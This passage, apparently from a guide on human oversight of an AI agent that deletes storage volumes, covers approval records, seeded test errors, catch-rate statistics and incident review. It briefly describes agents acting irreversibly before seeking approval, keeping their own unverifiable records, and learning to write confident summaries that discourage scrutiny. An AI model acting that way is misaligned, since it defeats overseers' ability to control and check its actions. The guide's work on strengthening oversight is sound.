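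The data owner should decide how long the hold lasts, because that depends on how the business uses the data. The hold should cover the longest time that could pass before anyone noticed the loss, plus the time needed to trace the cause and restore the data. For vol-0417, that is 92 days between billing runs plus about a week of work, or roughly 100 days. Keeping the volume that long costs about €130. The billing software should have no access to the data during the hold, so that if it still needs the data, it fails on 1 January and alerts somebody while the volume still exists.

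EU data protection law generally gives a company one month to act on a person's request to erase their personal data. The data owner therefore needs a separate, shorter deletion process for those requests, and mistakes in it will be harder to reverse.

A company can't count on a vendor's private backups to undo a mistake unless the contract gives it a right to them. A reply in the thread told the customer who had erased the data inside a database that nothing could be done without backups the customer had set up. The customer later pointed out that Railway keeps disaster copies. The contract should specify what the vendor keeps, for how long, and how soon it must answer a request to restore.

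When the hold ends, the software should notify the data owner of what it is about to erase, and wait if the notice goes to an address that no longer exists. The company most needs a named person's consent for this final erasure because it is permanent.

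## Recording approvals and testing whether they are real

When a named person approves the final erasure, the log records their name and the time. If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the company will know whom to question, but it will need a fuller record to tell whether that person could have known better. It also needs to find out, before anything goes wrong, whether its approvers notice bad proposals.

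### What an approval record should hold

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for human oversight called tracing, which requires that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A name in a log is not evidence of understanding or influence, so the record also has to include what the approver saw, did and asked.

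AWS advises customers to log the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision and the reasons for it, any escalation, and the times of the request and the reply. It also recommends storing the full context before asking for approval. Without that record, an inventory entry that an engineer saw in December may have changed by the time someone checks it in January.

Suppose the company now holds deleted volumes for 100 days, but still scores the deletions as permanent because nobody has finished testing the restore. It hasn't yet replaced the first approval screen, and on 3 December two engineers approve the deletion of vol-0417.

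| Item | Entry for vol-0417 |
|---|---|
| Proposal as shown | A saved copy of the screen: idle for 63 days, saves €40 a month, no dependencies found |
| Model version | The agent's September version; the model owner last tested the April version |
| Data version | The inventory as of 2 December, which lists no contents for vol-0417 |
| Rule applied | Permanent change to one team's own systems: two approvers |
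| Who approved | Engineer A at 14:02, then engineer B at 14:31, who could see A's approval |
| What they opened | A opened the activity log; B opened nothing |
| How long they took | A 48 seconds, B 11 seconds |
| Objections | A wrote "Who owns this?" and got no reply; B wrote nothing |
| What ran | Deletion of vol-0417 at 14:32, with the data held until 13 March |

The last row lets an investigator confirm that the software deleted the approved volume and did so after approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, it has notified the person but given them no control.

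The approval and deletion software should write this record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. In one of the seven software projects covered by *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents, the agent itself kept the data on reviewers' findings, and nobody can check its account against a transcript.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

If 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, or 2 per cent, a perfect reviewer approves the other 980.

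| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 20 of 20 |
| Catches 14 harmful proposals and refuses 6 good ones | 98% | 14 of 20 |
| Refuses 20 proposals at random | 98% | 0.4 of 20, on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 20 |

The first three reviewers have the same approval rate, though one of them catches almost nothing. Even the reviewer who approves everything has a rate only 2 percentage points higher than the perfect reviewer's. For the company's permanent changes, of which about 1 in 200 is bad, that gap is only half a point. The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is equally hard to interpret. A target for refusals wouldn't help, since an engineer could meet it by refusing proposals at random.

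### More useful measures

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that organisations can measure the quality of oversight from how reviewers behave. The first four measures below come from their inventory. The fifth is a simple form of the audits they recommend, in which someone re-examines past decisions.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
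|---|---|---|
| Review time | Complicated changes take no longer than simple ones | The approver may have been on the phone |
| Disagreement | Refusals become rarer during a long session | The agent may have improved |
| Requests for evidence | The approver asks for no more when the stakes rise | People can open a record without reading it |
| Seeded errors | The approver accepts a proposal that somebody made bad on purpose | The planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones |
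| Later reversals | Staff have to undo approved changes | Some mistakes take months to appear |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the agent's own writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants used a coding agent to write short programs. They fixed 28 of 71 planted defects that the automatic checks did not catch. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns very little by asking approvers whether they are sure.

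The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were of little use for comparing one person with another, but they did track changes within the same person. It therefore seems better to compare an engineer's review with that engineer's usual habits than with a faster colleague's.

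Counting checks would have overstated the quality of the reviews. Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 reviews, but only 35 reviews included a targeted check that produced evidence of the defect. Engineer A's check of the activity log was of the less useful kind, because it could only confirm the 63 idle days.

Organisations can also measure how much human review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

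### Seeded errors, from airports to approval queues

A seeded error is a known bad proposal placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell and colleagues call it a canary. Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, records whether the security officer spots it, and then notifies the officer that it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

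That 88 per cent may overstate how well the officers would find a real weapon, because people can score well by learning to recognise the test images. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images, and their ratings implied that 34 per cent of such images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible. Officers gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those projected onto bags.

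The company's seeds could be recognizable too, for instance if they all arrived on Monday mornings or named volumes that no engineer had heard of. The model owner should build them from real past mistakes. Some should be omissions, in which everything on the screen is true but the decisive fact is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. Human approvers may do better, but vol-0417 is this kind of case, and a company that seeds only wrong volume numbers would not learn whether its approvers catch omissions.

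### Why people miss rare errors

People overlook things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also reports lower detection when targets appear in 2 per cent of images, and notes that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

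People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from their surroundings, or because they become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80, very large) but had no reliable effect on their ability to distinguish one. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true effect is probably smaller. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 in 100, whereas the company's bad permanent changes are about 1 in 200.

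Seeded errors make bad proposals less rare, so they might improve approvers' performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T or O among similar letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary trials from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. But when every extra trial contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Seeding only wrong volume numbers might likewise teach engineers to check only numbers.

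Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, perhaps because hearing "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times leads people to expect nothing. The recommendation is compatible with this finding if the company gives immediate feedback on planted targets but does not congratulate engineers on each harmless approval.

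Other experiments are less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader with many planted targets could outperform two readers without them. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms without convincingly improving readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets, and they advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Planting bad changes for approvers to catch is therefore no substitute for a second approver who knows the data, and it may make engineers refuse more good changes.

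Searching a picture for a letter is also very different from judging whether to approve a deletion. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The company can't use a catch rate from an airport or a laboratory, so it has to measure its own.

### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose the engineers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. The obvious conclusion is that they catch 70 per cent of bad proposals, but 20 is a small number and luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With p as the share caught, n as the number of seeds and z as 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it runs between the two values of

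(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Seeds caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | about 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | about 84% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | about 60% to 78% |

A score of 14 out of 20 is thus compatible with engineers who miss half of all bad proposals and with engineers who miss one in seven. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84 per cent. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) gives a real example. A second AI agent reviewed a coding agent's work 20 times and found a material problem eight times. The paper's 95 per cent interval, from a slightly more cautious method, runs from 19.1 to 63.9 per cent.

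Comparisons need even more seeds. If the engineers catch 14 of 20 in spring and 10 of 20 in autumn, the drop could easily be chance. The company would need about 90 seeds in each season to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 70 to 50 per cent. Ranking individuals is riskier, because even if all three engineers truly catch 70 per cent, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will score 11 or fewer out of 20 and appear to be performing poorly.

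The company has time for 100 seeds a year. At 4 minutes for each of two approvers, they would take about 13 hours, or a little over 3 minutes per working day, which fits into the 8 minutes the plan leaves spare. The seeds would make up about 5 per cent of the permanent changes the engineers see.

These intervals account only for chance, not for an unrepresentative choice of seeded errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. A manager could produce almost any catch rate by choosing which errors to seed, so the company should set the mix in advance and report the results for each kind of error separately.

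### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents not only tires approvers but also erodes the abilities that supervision requires, because people who stop doing a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an irony of automation, since operators of better machines get less practice at handling failures. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

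Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that an explanation helps only a reader who is still alert enough to question it, and that no screen can make up for an overlong shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on users' preferences is a poor remedy when users prefer the fluent answers that make them less vigilant.

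The replies are reasonable, but the paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Part of its evidence for lost ability concerns people who wrote essays with AI, which is different from approving deletions. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a small counterexample: participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. But that gain came within a single session, and Mitchell and colleagues are worried about months and years. A company that seeds errors can check whether its approvers catch fewer of them over time.

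Their remedies are easy enough to adopt without settling the argument. Besides monitoring, they include deliberate friction, limits on which decisions reach a person, training, breaks and rotation, and roles that reward careful checking. An engineer at the company could stay in practice by spending half an hour a week tracing one volume without the agent.

### Surveillance, gaming and seeds that run

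Recording every click and pause is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that managers may reuse the data to judge staff. The company should tell its engineers what it records and that some proposals are seeds, report catch rates for the team, and keep individual figures out of decisions on pay and dismissal. Each engineer would see only about 67 seeds a year, too few to distinguish finely between individuals, although airports do judge individuals by such scores.

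Measures also lose their value once people have a reason to improve the number instead of the work. An engineer can leave a request open while doing something else, or open every link without reading any. Seeds are harder to game because the engineer doesn't know which requests are seeds, but an engineer who refused every request would still catch them all. The catch rate is therefore useful only alongside the number of good changes refused.

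The worst outcome is that somebody approves a seed and the software carries it out, so approving a seed must never make it run, as in Anthropic's test with paid testers. The deletion software should keep a list of seeds, hidden from the agent and the approvers, and refuse to run anything on it. Since that block might fail, each seed should also point to a decoy volume full of worthless data. Somebody has to give the decoy a believable history, or it will look fake.

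Seeds can also create a false sense of safety, because an engineer who suspects that an alarming request is only a test might approve it, believing it can't run. The company should treat approving a seed as seriously as any other miss, and say so beforehand.

### What to change when a test fails

When a reviewer misses a seeded defect, the record shows how far the review got. The 43 defects that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix suggest where reviews tend to stop. The last column of the table applies these stopping points to the company.

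| Where the review stopped | Cases | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compulsory check | 6 | Send the approver fewer requests |
| A generic check, such as rerunning a supplied example | 23 | Name the most useful check on the screen |
| A check for the wrong risk | 5 | Send the request to someone who knows the data |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person misread | 5 | Reword the evidence and use the case in training |
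| Recognition of the defect, without a successful repair | 4 | Find out whether anything makes refusing difficult |

More than half of these failures came after a generic check, which suggests that telling people to be more careful would have achieved little. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed canary should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Those measures suit an approver who is tired or inexperienced, but they don't help when the screen leaves out a fact the approver needs.

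The effect of a visible failure may not last either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between, though the second figure comes from six people. Bonuses are another option, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although rarity had more influence than reward.

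If the catch rate stays low after these changes, the company should stop relying on the approval. At a rate of 30 per cent, the policy owner would do better to forbid the agent from taking that type of action, or to extend the hold, than to keep collecting approvals.

### Reviewing an incident

On 1 January the billing software can't find its records. The executor team restores vol-0417 by noon, but the company has lost a morning. Somebody looks up the deletion and finds that two engineers approved it. If the inquiry stopped there, the engineers would be left in the moral crumple zone, and the next volume could be deleted the same way.

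According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The investigator can check each condition against the record from 3 December, leaving out anything learned since.

The error was barely detectable because the saved screen doesn't mention billing and the inventory entry was blank. Engineer A knew enough to ask who owned the volume, but had no colleague who could answer and no button for forwarding the question. Both engineers could have refused, but the record can't show whether refusing was easy in practice, so the investigator has to ask them.

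The investigator then traces the other entries to the people who control them. The policy owner's rule treated an unlabelled volume as one team's own disk. It should have given a volume with no recorded contents the worst score and put it off limits to the agent. The model owner had not tested the September version. The integrator let B see A's approval. B should explain why the approval took only 11 seconds, but if B usually takes 12 seconds and a manager has seen that figure every month, the manager should explain it too.

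To find out how much depended on these two engineers, the company can disguise the proposal and include it among the requests reviewed by ten other engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If eight of them approve it, replacing A and B would probably change little.

The investigator should also look for effects that the restore did not reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways an agent's error can spread, including contamination, where the agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it. For example, after the deletion, the agent may have marked vol-0417 as retired in the inventory and then proposed removing the billing software's access to it. Restoring the files would not correct the inventory entry or the proposal.

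Each finding then needs an owner, a date and a test. For example, the policy owner might change the rule by the end of January, then submit a test request in February to delete another volume with no recorded contents. If the request still reaches two engineers with the option to approve it, the company hasn't fixed the problem.
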